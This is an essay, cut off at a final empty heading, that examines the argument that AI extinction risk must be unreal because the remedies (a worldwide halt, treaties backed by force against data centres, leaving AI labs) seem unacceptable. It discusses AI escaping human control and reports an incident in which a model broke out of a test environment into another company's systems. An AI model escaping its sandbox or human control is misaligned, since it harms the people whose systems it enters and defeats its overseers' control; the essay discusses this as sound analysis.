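# Rejecting arguments for AI risk because of what they would require

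## How the argument runs and what it takes for granted

People sometimes reject a factual claim because they cannot accept what they would have to do if it were true. Suppose a mechanic tells a woman that her brakes are close to failing. She thinks that if he is right, she will have to miss her sister's wedding tomorrow, two hundred miles away. She has already decided that she can't miss it, so she concludes that the mechanic must be exaggerating the problem with her brakes.

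The same pattern turns up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some researchers hold that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction or a catastrophe of similar size. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly gave such a warning. Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) quickly agreed that AI could well kill everyone. The journalist who wrote about the episode for Fortune (2026) recalled a friend from outside technology reporting asking her two questions together: what she thought about the coming apocalypse, and what to do about it. Some people answer the second question first and use that answer to decide the first. They say that if the danger were real, governments would have to impose a halt on AI by force, or researchers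 would have to give up their careers. They hold that nobody can accept such demands and conclude that the danger cannot be real.

### The argument in five lines

Written out, the reasoning looks like this:

1. Advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe (the *danger premise*).
2. If that danger is real, a particular measure, such as a worldwide halt to AI development, would be effective, permissible and worth its cost (the *bridging premise*).
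3. So we ought to take that measure (the *practical conclusion*).
4. But the measure is unacceptable, and it is not the case that we ought to take it.
5. So the danger premise is false.

Lines 1 to 3 are the case for acting. Lines 4 and 5 reverse it by inferring from an unacceptable practical conclusion that a premise is false. We can call this step *backward inference*.

The step gets its force from *modus tollens*, a form of argument that runs: if P then Q; not Q; so not P. The form is valid, meaning that its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. If P were true, Q would be true as well, but Q is false, so P must be false. Validity does not depend on who is arguing or why. Someone who doubts a problem because they dislike the proposed solution, which psychologists call *solution aversion*, can still produce a valid argument.

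The mistake is to put the danger premise alone in the place of P, when the practical conclusion follows only from the danger premise and the bridging premise together. The valid version runs: if both premises are true, we ought to take the measure; it is not the case that we ought to; so at least one of the premises is false. Logic alone doesn't justify line 5's choice of which premise to reject. The woman with the brakes has overlooked that she could take the train to the wedding. Her mechanic can be right about the brakes, because the false premise is "if the brakes are failing, I must miss it".

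To reach line 5, she would have to be more confident in the bridging premise than in her doubts about the brakes. Someone who is sure of both premises can also run the argument forwards and conclude that the drastic measure is required, even if they dislike it.

Each premise also combines several claims. Lawfare's review of a 2025 book on the danger found that the case for extinction depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to align an AI system, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. On the practical side, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) separates the same book's claim about extinction from two others that a decision to act would need: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must enact it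 now. According to the paper, the book argues for these two far less fully. Line 4 settles little, as a rough count shows. Three claims about the danger and the three parts of the bridging premise (that the action is effective, permissible and worth its drawbacks) can be true or false in sixty-four combinations, and rejecting the practical conclusion rules out only the one in which all six are true.

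### What the measures are

The bridging premise always concerns a particular measure, so it matters which one the speaker has in mind. The mildest measure in this debate is a temporary pause. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month moratorium on training the most capable AI models. Training is the large computation that produces a model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk non-profit, thought this far too little. His article in TIME magazine that month, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. They would also track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improve.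 If a country outside the agreement were building such a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to give preventing extinction by AI priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of such an exchange. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader stressed that the article sets out a policy for hypothetical cases and calls for no specific strike now. Another replied that attacking states that never signed a treaty is not the same as enforcing it.

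Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the longer case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) with anything like present methods, everyone will die. On the book's website they published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, warning that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law and that they mean the text as an illustration. The draft would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a computation). Developers would have to report runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to a new international agency before starting them. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, which is more than ten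 times the limit. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth around $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a facility that the agency monitors. The agency's council could grant exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

The book itself suggests a stricter limit of eight chips. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* answers yes to the complaint in its title and adds that research should be banned too. It grants that something would be lost, but accepts the loss because it holds that a limit set too high kills everyone, while one set too low hampers a few people's projects.

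*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* is more guarded about force than the TIME article was, though the substance is close. It says that military force "may be required" against a state determined to press ahead, that this is not ideal, and that governments should make the threat clear in advance so that they never have to carry it out. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Under *Article XII* of the draft treaty, states may sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware where they have credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence. This applies to states outside the treaty as well as to members. Except in emergencies, they must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, must stop when the threat has gone, and may not be a pretext for taking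 territory or changing a regime.

A later MIRI proposal starts from a weaker premise about the danger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable and justifies a halt, potentially for decades, under an agreement led by the United States and China. They keep the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the possibility of force. They also list the halt's drawbacks: the loss of beneficial AI capabilities, some added risk of authoritarian rule (though they think the present course carries more), the end of America's lead in AI, possible leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses to industry and financial markets.

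Leaving AI work is a different kind of measure because individuals can take it without a treaty. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against joining the laboratories building the most capable models, even to do safety research. Its author expects that helping with frontier research will prove "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make", and thinks most safety work at the laboratories enables or excuses further scaling. *Do you work at an AI lab?* pleads with people already working at such companies to quit, and promises that if they do, the disaster will not happen. That promise is a small-scale example of a demanding bridging premise. It may hold if nearly everyone leaves, but it is much harder to believe that one resignation would prevent the disaster.

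### Three meanings of "unacceptable"

Line 4 has to deny an "ought", since line 3 asserts one. The word "unacceptable" does not always do so.

"Unacceptable" can mean *morally wrong*. Someone who thinks it wrong to bomb a data centre with people inside, or to gamble with nuclear war, holds that we ought not to do these things. If we set aside tragic dilemmas in which every option is wrong, it follows that the claim that we ought to do them is false. This is the only sense of "unacceptable" that directly contradicts the practical conclusion.

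It can also mean *too costly or unwelcome*. A patient may dread chemotherapy and still be right to have it, so dreading a measure does not show that we should avoid it. The measure's costs count against an "ought" only once we have compared them with the harm it would prevent, and the size of that harm depends on how likely the catastrophe is. One forum reader who answered Yudkowsky's TIME article wrote that the plan makes sense for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99 per cent, and is insane for someone who puts it below 20. The reader objected to bombing Chinese data centres but supported efforts towards international treaties, and these positions are consistent. But a person who calls a halt too costly *because* the danger is small has already answered the question in line 1, and so cannot offer line 4 as evidence about it.

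The remaining sense is *impossible to carry out*. Impossibility defeats an "ought" only if nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. This principle, known as "ought implies can", is usually credited to Kant, and many philosophers accept some version of it. The harder question is whether the measure really is impossible, since people often call things impossible that are merely unlikely. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and claim only that it would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposal replies that many policies lack political will until they suddenly have it, and sketches a path that begins with much smaller steps, such as a joint American and Chinese pledge not to use AI for cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What Would It Take to Shut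 Down Global AI Development?* that a halt is physically easier than one might expect, because the production of AI chips depends on a few key suppliers.

They expect states to keep to a ban if leaders believe that building superintelligence is suicide, but they allow that a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try. So whether the ban would work depends partly on how many people accept the danger premise, and in how strong a form. A critic may fairly doubt that leaders can be persuaded, but this is different from doubting that the machines are dangerous.

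The three senses match the three parts of the bridging premise fairly closely, since a wrongful measure is not permissible, an excessively burdensome one is not worthwhile, and an impossible one is not effective. So whatever supports line 4 also seems to count against line 2, and anyone who wants to reach line 5 has to explain why we should reject line 1 instead. They would have to hold that the measure would be right if the danger were real, and also know that it is in fact wrong without first having decided that the danger is unreal. The main dispute is over whether anyone can be in that position.

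### Two neighbouring inferences

Two other arguments often appear alongside this one. The simpler is that human extinction sounds incredible, so the warning must be false. This disputes the danger premise directly and requires no view about remedies. If a free and harmless software patch would remove the whole risk, nobody could object to what acting would require, and the backward inference would lack its starting premise. But a person who finds the story incredible would still find it just as incredible, and would have to defend that judgement on the evidence about AI.

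The other argument is that the people who warn about AI risk cannot believe what they say, because they keep their pensions and their jobs, some of them at the companies they warn about. In a harsher version, sincere believers would turn to violence. This argument too can be put as a modus tollens: if they believed the warnings, they would act on them, and they don't, so they don't believe them. But this conclusion is about their state of mind, not about whether the risk is real. A doctor who smokes may privately doubt that smoking causes lung cancer, or may simply be weak-willed, but smoking causes lung cancer in either case.

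## The case for letting an unacceptable conclusion count against the premises

People who defend backward inference think the conclusion "we must be ready to bomb data centres" is a sign that the argument for it contains a mistake. They think anyone who reaches it should go back and look for the mistake, as a pupil would after calculating that 4,000 passengers fit on a bus.

### Comparing confidence

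The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore gave this way of reasoning its best-known defence. In lectures from 1910 and 1911, later published as *Some Main Problems of Philosophy*, he considered two of David Hume's principles, which together imply that Moore could not know that the pencil in front of him existed. Moore answered that he did know it, that he could not know it if Hume's principles were true, and that "one or both of them" must therefore be false. In a later essay, *Four Forms of Scepticism*, he identified four assumptions behind a similar argument by Bertrand Russell. He was more certain that he knew he was looking at a pencil than he was of any one of the four, let alone all of them.

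Moore's rule is to compare how confident we are that the conclusion is false with how confident we are that every premise is true, and to give up the belief we are less confident in. Long arguments do badly because we can't be more confident in all the premises together than in the least certain one, and we are usually less confident. The rule doesn't require us to identify the false premise, just as a pupil who gets an absurd answer can know she has made a mistake before she finds it.

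If people applied the rule crudely, they could reject any proof that surprised them, and arguments could never teach them anything surprising. Thomas Kelly tried to give the rule better support in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?* (2005). *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, which disputes his position, describes it as the view that we should keep our judgements about particular cases and give up the general principles that conflict with them. This fits how philosophers usually test a principle, by checking what it implies about clear cases. A theory of knowledge that implies nobody knows they have hands, for example, fails one of the clearest tests.

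Critics reply that astronomy has often proved common sense wrong. In 1600 most people were surer that the ground stood still than they were of anything in Copernicus. They were wrong, and choosing the belief they were more confident in would have kept them wrong. A feeling of certainty therefore needs some independent support. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, raises a different objection to Kelly, using what Roderick Chisholm called the problem of the criterion: we need examples of knowledge to find a test for it, and we need a test to tell which examples are genuine. Pickavance thinks there are only two ways out of this circle, that one of them is a form of scepticism, and that Kelly's case against the sceptic fails.

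Moore's defenders can accept the point about astronomy. Telescopes and measurements eventually gave the premises of Copernicus's successors better support than the belief that the earth stands still. Purely abstract arguments rarely get that kind of support, so it matters a good deal whether the case for AI danger is more like astronomy or more like scepticism. It seems to be partly like both, since researchers can measure what present systems do but must still rely largely on argument to predict what a far more capable system would do.

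The comparison becomes harder when the conclusion is an "ought". Moore could see the pencil without first deciding whether Hume was right, but what we ought to do depends on the facts, so our certainty about it usually rests on assumptions about them. The woman with the failing brakes was sure that she should drive to the wedding because she assumed her car was sound. Once the mechanic has questioned that assumption, she can't use her certainty as evidence against him. Someone could avoid this difficulty by being sure that a measure is wrong *however* great the danger, but that judgement contradicts the bridging premise, not the danger premise. Kelly's preference for cases over principles has the same result. A firm judgement that nobody may gamble with nuclear war is a good reason to drop the general principle "Do whatever most reduces the chance of extinction", but it doesn't bear on the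 danger premise, which is a forecast about machines.

But we can sometimes know what ought to be done without working out the facts ourselves, because someone else has already worked them out. Suppose a stranger tells a swimmer that there are sharks in the bay. If that were true, the lifeguard ought to close the beach. But the lifeguard is competent, has watched the water all morning and has judged it right to keep the beach open, so the swimmer concludes that there are no sharks. Her backward inference is sensible. Many people seem to reason similarly about AI, thinking that if the danger were serious, governments would have acted by now.

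A swimmer who infers from an open beach that the water is safe is assuming that the lifeguard has looked at the water and would close the beach if he saw a fin. It is doubtful that governments have met both conditions in the case of AI. Anthropic's head of alignment agrees that AI could well kill everyone, so at least one person whose job is to watch for the danger is warning of it. The swimmer is also relying entirely on the lifeguard as a witness, and how unwelcome it would be to close the beach on a hot day plays no part in her reasoning.

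### Moral judgement as evidence

A surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and a healthy visitor whose organs would save all five. A moral theory whose only rule is to save as many lives as possible seems to require him to kill the visitor. Most people conclude that the theory is wrong, even if they have no better theory to replace it. In John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, we adjust our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together, so such verdicts count as evidence. Defenders of backward inference ask why a verdict that can overturn a moral theory should not also count against a factual claim that would justify the same killing.

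We can't rule out moral opinions as evidence about the facts just because they are moral, since some moral claims have factual consequences. For example, if "ought" implies "can", and I ought to repay a loan tomorrow, then I am able to repay it.

Peter van Inwagen built a much more ambitious argument of this type in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). It concerns *determinism*, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Van Inwagen argues as follows:

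1. If determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world long before our birth.
2. We have no say over the laws or over the distant past, and so no say over what follows from them.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody has free will.
4. Without free will, nobody is morally responsible for anything.
5. But people are plainly responsible for some of what they do.
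6. So determinism is false.

Van Inwagen relies partly on a moral judgement to reach line 6, which is a claim about physics. His argument has the same structure as the one about AI. Determinism corresponds to the danger premise, lines 2 to 4 correspond to the bridging premise, and the unacceptable result is that no murderer has ever been to blame.

John Martin Fischer objects that our view of ourselves as responsible people should not depend on what physicists might discover. Suppose that scientists have long believed that the laws of nature leave a 1 per cent chance that we will act otherwise than we do, and they then announce that the true figure is zero. Fischer doesn't think that we should then stop blaming murderers or thanking friends. If he is right, responsibility is compatible with determinism, so our certainty that we are responsible is no evidence against determinism. The mistake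 is instead in the reasoning from determinism to the conclusion that no one is responsible.

Van Inwagen concedes that if science one day gave us compelling reasons to believe in determinism, we should become compatibilists, who think free will and determinism can both be real. Fischer calls this flip-flopping. Van Inwagen would keep the moral judgement and give up the premise that determinism rules out free will. So he uses the moral judgement only to conclude that some premise is false, and the direct evidence about physics to decide which one.

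A defender can accept this. While physics has not settled whether determinism is true, a philosopher who finds lines 2 to 4 compelling has some reason to doubt it, and will revise that view if the evidence changes. Someone who finds the bridging premise about AI compelling might likewise treat a moral judgement as a reason to doubt the danger while direct evidence for it is thin.

The AI argument needs the moral judgement that we ought not to halt AI, but how plausible that is depends on the size of the risk. A halt that would be foolish if the risk were one in a billion might be wise if it were one in three. Van Inwagen's moral premise, that some people are to blame for what they do, doesn't depend on the stakes in this way, so he can hold it firmly before he looks at the physics. It's hard to find a similar premise for AI that doesn't either assume the danger is small or rule out a halt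 at any level of danger. The surgeon's case has a related weakness as a model, because people who are horrified by the killing give up a moral theory without doubting that the five patients are ill.

Still, we are sometimes right to distrust a factual claim because of what it would license. Imagine a broadcaster who tells members of one ethnic group that their neighbours are secretly planning to murder them, and that they must strike first. A decent listener will doubt the story, and should, because someone who wants a massacre has a motive to invent a plot. This reason concerns the speaker's reliability and doesn't depend on any theory of moral knowledge. The wrongness of the massacre can't itself make the plot unlikely, since killing the neighbours' children would be wrong even if some of their parents were plotting.

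### Distrust of persuasive arguments

Some people have no settled view about halts or airstrikes, but know from experience that clever people can talk them into things. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes this problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he republished in 2019. He read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around the theory that Venus was once a comet, and found him convincing. He then found Velikovsky's critics just as convincing, and then the replies to the critics, until he stopped trusting his own reactions. He reasons that if false arguments in some field sound as good to him as true ones, he can't judge an argument there by how good it sounds. He concludes that he should keep believing what he believed before, which in ancient history means siding with the professors.

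Phil Goetz made a related point about whole cultures in *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009). Goetz noticed that people who grow up in a religion learn which of its commands they can safely ignore, such as the one about stoning adulterers. Converts have not learned this and sometimes try to obey those commands. Goetz compares the habit of ignoring them to antibodies. Someone who learns to reason consistently may lose the antibodies while keeping the dangerous belief, and then act on it. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* puts the idea in logical form: once you accept that P implies Q, believing P commits you to Q, and a bad idea may have infected your thinking about P. Goetz suggests paying attention to your feelings, because feeling repelled by a conclusion may be a sign that you have lost a protection you needed.

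Readers of the post soon applied it to AI. One thought the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) looked strange because its founders had acted on the belief, which other people only profess, that everyone's life matters equally. Another replied that plenty of people want to save the world, but that the institute's method put them off because it reminded them of science fiction.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give a more systematic account of why long abstract arguments warrant caution. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. Small differences in the premises or definitions, they argue, can lead to very different conclusions. Other people find it hard to check every step, so errors and motivated reasoning can stay hidden. The further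 an argument moves from observation, the less reliable it may become, even if each step looks sound. They add that outsiders to any community will "prudently" be slower to accept its arguments as the chains of reasoning grow longer.

Arithmetic supports them. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent. With twenty steps it is about 36 per cent. An insider who has grown used to every step may not notice how far the chance that the whole argument is right has fallen.

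But the same arithmetic shows that this protection is limited. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies a halt. If each step is 95 per cent likely, it takes forty-five steps to bring the probability of the whole chain below that figure, though eleven are enough if each step is only 80 per cent likely. So a listener can't judge the argument by its length alone and has to look at the steps. The calculation also gives only the chance that this particular argument works, and the conclusion may still be true for some other reason.

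The most troubling objection comes from one of Goetz's own examples. Many Americans in the founding period professed that all people are equal while keeping slaves, and Goetz says that large blind spots protected them from acting on what they professed. He compares these blind spots to antibodies, but the people who lost them were reasoning correctly. A slaveholder who found abolition repellent, and took that feeling as a warning that he had followed an abstract principle too far, would have gone on owning slaves.

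The defenders can answer by making a more modest recommendation. Goetz ends by saying that it may help most just to know that this could happen to you. He doesn't tell readers to reject whatever repels them. Alexander is even glad that some people never acquire his caution. He thinks they are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but also that only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. On this view, a few people should pursue strange arguments, and most should resist them until those few have results to show.

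That is a reasonable division of labour, but it doesn't establish line 5. A person who ignores an argument keeps their earlier belief and gains no new reason to think the conclusion false. Alexander can defer to the professors on ancient history, but there is no agreed expert view on AI, because some of the specialists are giving the warning. The distrust ought to apply to arguments for safety as well as arguments for risk. Leibo and colleagues worry about people who rely on long chains of reasoning for assurances of safety, and they say explicitly that they do not mean to dismiss the severity of the potential risks.

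Alexander treats the warnings about AI differently from the way he treats Velikovsky. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, a reply to the psychologist, he defends the claim that AI will become more intelligent than people, and insists that he needs only a short argument for it. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass us. This partly answers the complaint about long chains of argument, but a further argument has to connect greater intelligence with catastrophe.

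### Andreessen's essay

Philosophers state their inferences more carefully than people do in public argument, where one paragraph may attack a forecast, a policy and the people who defend both. In a well-known example, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, devotes a section of *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) to whether AI will kill us all.

Andreessen first attacks the danger premise directly, calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that evolution has primed animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, it has no goals because it is not alive, and it will no more come to life than a toaster will. This argument doesn't depend on what anyone proposes to do about AI, though it may still be a poor one. A chess program isn't alive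 either, but it can still work towards beating its opponent, so Andreessen needs to show that a machine must be alive before it can work towards a result that harms us.

He then says that believers in "killer AI" want "bizarre and extreme restrictions", from a ban on development to airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war. After that he returns to the danger premise and asks what would falsify it, and how we would know we were getting into a danger zone. These are fair questions about evidence, and again they would be just as fair if the believers were asking for no restrictions.

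Andreessen writes that he will question the believers' motives, which he would not normally do, because their position is "so non-scientific and so extreme" and already includes calls for physical violence. He suggests three explanations. Some of the people who build AI want credit for the importance of their work, as John von Neumann thought Robert Oppenheimer did when Oppenheimer expressed guilt about the atomic bomb. Other believers, he suggests, are paid to be alarmed, and the rest have joined a cult.

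Andreessen treats the extremity of the proposals as evidence about the people who make them. He comes nearest to backward inference a little later, when he says that the believers have no "secret knowledge" that would make their extremism logical and have simply whipped themselves into a frenzy. But their extremism can't show which explanation is right, because someone with good grounds for believing that everyone is about to die would make extreme proposals too. To tell the two apart, we have to look at the grounds, which brings us back to his comparison of AI to a toaster. When Andreessen concludes that the cult's extreme beliefs should not determine the future of laws and society, he is rejecting the practical conclusion, and he never writes that AI must be safe because airstrikes would be intolerable.

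Andreessen also picks an extreme opponent. He treats Yudkowsky's proposals as characteristic of AI's critics, but the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs points out in an annotated copy of the essay that Yudkowsky is hardly a typical critic. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, yet he complains that Andreessen never seriously addresses the question and only calls people names. That is a little harsh, because the category-error argument does address it, though only in two short paragraphs. Andreessen spends far longer on the cult.

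### The Persuasion essay against a ban

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, wrote *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026) in reply to Andrea Miotti's call in the same magazine for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. Its subtitle is "You can't ban something that doesn't exist". Kaplan starts from a factual claim about the technology and uses it to argue against the policy. This is the reverse of a backward inference, though it could be mistaken for one at a glance.

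In most of the essay, he directly attacks what he calls the pillars of the doomers' argument. He denies that intelligence is a quantity by which we can compare machines with people, and says it is a subjective judgement, more like beauty. He denies that programs can go on improving themselves without limit. A programmer might cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but the browser will never fetch the page before you ask for it. He also denies that computers have goals apart from the ones we give them.

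All three are claims about how AI works, so evidence can count against them. One commenter questioned the relevance of the point about intelligence, since the systems are plainly getting better at programming, writing and mathematics. Kaplan bases his claim about goals partly on an incident, then a day old, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He notes that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the model to pursue complex attacks, and that the model finished its task and reported the results. People can investigate whether the model was only pursuing the task it had been set, but arguments about the downsides of a ban can't settle that question.

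In a few sentences, he criticizes the warning for its effects. He calls it "counterproductive" because it risks drowning out more sober discussion, and he worries that hampering AI might deprive us of vaccines and other defences against real threats. The first objection is an appeal to consequences, because a warning can distract people and still be true. The loss of vaccines is a drawback of the remedy, and it matters when we decide whether a ban is worth having.

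Near the end, Kaplan rejects the ban itself. He argues that nobody has a test that separates a superintelligent system from an ordinary one, so an effective ban would have to stop all the related research and take the most advanced systems off the market. Inspectors who spotted a large data centre from space could not tell whether it was training an AI, mining bitcoin or streaming films. These are objections to the bridging premise, and they are serious for anyone drafting a treaty. Kaplan then asks how we might protect ourselves from malevolent AI if the proposed solutions aren't viable. His answer is benevolent AI, along with regulation that encourages good uses and suppresses harmful ones. He does not make the backward inference, which would be that there is nothing to fear because no ban can work.

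## The case that the cost of a remedy says nothing about the danger

Advanced AI could be dangerous even if no ban on it would work. People who reject backward inference argue that it could also be dangerous no matter how much stopping it would cost. Whether an AI system would escape human control depends on how people build, train and use it, and the cost of stopping doesn't change any of these. If pension funds doubled their holdings in AI companies tomorrow, a halt would hurt many more people, but the systems would be no more or less dangerous.

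If anything, the cost of a remedy may rise with the danger. A more capable system does more useful work, so giving it up costs more, and it could also do more damage if it escaped control. People are also less likely to adopt an expensive remedy, which leaves the danger in place. On this view, learning that a halt would be ruinously expensive is a slight reason to worry more.

### The appeal to consequences

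An *appeal to consequences* treats the good or bad results of a claim being true, or of people believing it, as evidence about whether it is true. ICAR's dictionary entry *Ad consequentiam* gives the example "God must exist, because otherwise many people are praying for nothing".

In *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*, the philosopher Douglas Walton traces a similar but legitimate kind of argument back to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. Aristotle noticed that both sides of a debate about what to do can argue from results: education makes people envy us, so we should avoid it, but it also makes us wise, so we should seek it. Walton's modern example is a doctor who advises a patient to eat less salt because salt raises blood pressure. The form of this argument is fine because the question is what to do, though the patient can still ask how likely the bad result is, what the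 evidence for it is, and whether there are good results to set against it.

The problem arises when the question is what is true. Walton takes his main example from a 1964 logic textbook by Nicholas Rescher. A speaker claims that the United States had justice on its side in the Mexican War, and adds that questioning this would be unpatriotic and would comfort the enemy. Walton points out that the added remarks may well be true, and that they support the conclusion that people should not question the war's justice in public. But they are not evidence for the speaker's claim about the war. Walton thinks the two conclusions are easy to confuse, and that often nobody in the conversation notices the change of subject.

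In another of his examples, someone argues that a defendant must be found guilty because an acquittal would cause riots. The risk of riots might be a good reason to move the trial to another town, but it is not evidence that the defendant committed the crime. Similarly, the cost of halting AI may be a good reason to look for a cheaper measure, but it is not evidence that AI is safe.

A careful defender of backward inference will object that his premise is that we ought not to halt AI, not that a halt would be dreadful. But if the cost of a halt is his only reason for accepting that premise, he faces the earlier difficulty that nobody can call a halt too costly without first estimating the danger.

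Walton objects to only some moves between practical and factual questions. Legislators debating whether to build a dam may stop to ask engineers what it would cost and ecologists what harm it would do, then use the answers to make their decision. In backward inference, people instead use a decision about what to do to settle the facts.

### Conclusions written first

Yudkowsky made a more general case against this habit in *The Bottom Line* (2007), long before he wrote about airstrikes. He imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp make a box more or less likely to hold it. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B and leaves out the ones that favour box A. A curious inquirer lists all the signs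 on both boxes before writing down an 85 per cent chance that the diamond is in box B. Different signs would have changed the inquirer's figure but not the arguer's conclusion, which therefore shows only which owner paid more.

People can talk themselves out of believing in a danger because the remedy is expensive. Yudkowsky's example is a driver whose brakes squeal, and who looks for reasons why the car might be fine because he doesn't want to pay for new brakes. He is following the rule "Never repair anything expensive", and his safety depends on how good that rule is. Suppose the brakes are about to fail in thirty of every hundred cars that squeal. If a hundred drivers of such cars follow the rule, thirty of them will be driving with failing brakes, however good the arguments they think of afterwards.

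*Against the Bottom Line*, a later reply, also emphasizes how well the rule works. Following the car's manual or taking your mother's advice may be a good rule for reaching conclusions, even if it involves no weighing of evidence. So someone might defend the rule "Disbelieve any warning that calls for a very expensive remedy". It would be a good rule if such warnings were false more often than others, but they would have to show that from the record of past warnings, not from the expense alone.

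Proving that a critic of AI risk began by worrying about what a halt would require would not prove that he is wrong about AI. The clever arguer's choice of box is not evidence of what the box contains, but a buyer can still learn something from the blue stamp if he allows for the signs the arguer left out. Yudkowsky warns readers not to use his point as an all-purpose reply to conclusions they dislike, because when a clever arguer says the sun is shining, it is probably still daytime.

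Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* (2007) deals with people who want the facts to suit their policy. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed shops that would be allowed to sell banned products. Yudkowsky replied that some poor, honest mother of five would buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis and die. He meant this only as a prediction, though some people took it as an argument for regulation. He argues that a simple factual question has one right answer, so the strong evidence should be mostly on one side. A policy, however, has many effects, and he sees no reason to expect them to be all good or all bad. People who can't bear a mixed result tend either to deny that the woman would die or to decide that she deserved it. Yudkowsky thinks a tough-minded supporter of the shops would admit that she will die without deserving to, and would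 open them anyway because the benefits are greater.

This standard is demanding for both sides of the AI debate. Opponents of a halt should be able to oppose it without first proving that AI is safe, and supporters should be able to admit that it may delay medicines that would have saved lives. Yudkowsky's contrast between questions of fact and questions of policy is less tidy for AI than for his own factual example, whether life on Earth arose by natural selection. The claim that AI is dangerous is a forecast about machines that nobody has built yet, so honest people may well find evidence on both sides, though the cost of a halt isn't part of that evidence.

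### The cheap-remedy test

People can check whether what a remedy would require has affected their view of a danger by imagining that the remedy requires no sacrifice and seeing whether their estimate of the danger goes up.

Suppose astronomers report that an asteroid has a one in fifty chance of hitting the Earth in ten years, and that deflecting it would cost a tenth of the world's output until then. A finance minister calls this alarmist and puts the chance at one in a million. The next day, engineers discover that an old satellite could push the asteroid off course at no cost. The minister now agrees that the chance of a collision would be one in fifty if nobody used the satellite. The asteroid's orbit has not changed, so the cost of deflecting it must have influenced his first estimate.

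We can test this for AI by imagining that a benefactor offers to make up for everything anyone would lose from a worldwide halt, including the medicines, and that every government is ready to sign. The offer doesn't change how likely advanced AI would be to cause a catastrophe if we turned it down. Someone who put that chance at one in a thousand before the offer and one in ten after it has let what a halt would require affect their estimate of the danger.

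The test has to have people estimate the danger if nobody uses the remedy, because using it reduces the danger. Asking people whether they would accept the remedy would show very little about how large they think the danger is, since almost anyone would accept a free halt to avoid even a one in a million chance of extinction.

The test also works better with a benefactor than with an inventor. If researchers found an easy way to make every AI system obedient, they would learn that AI is easier to control than many people feared, and they should lower their estimate of the danger. The difficulty of controlling AI is part of the danger, whereas the cost of deflecting an asteroid doesn't affect its orbit. So it can be relevant that a remedy is expensive when the remedy is a way of making AI safe, but then the expense supports the premise that AI is dangerous.

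The test also applies to people who like the remedy. Someone who has always wanted to break up the big technology companies could imagine that the only protection against AI was to give those companies more power, and ask whether he would still be so convinced of the danger.

A person who is fooling himself about the danger can also fool himself about what he would think in an imaginary case, so passing the test proves little. Failing it doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, either. The minister's estimate of one in a million might have been right by luck, but he would need a better reason to believe it.

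### What costs can tell us about witnesses

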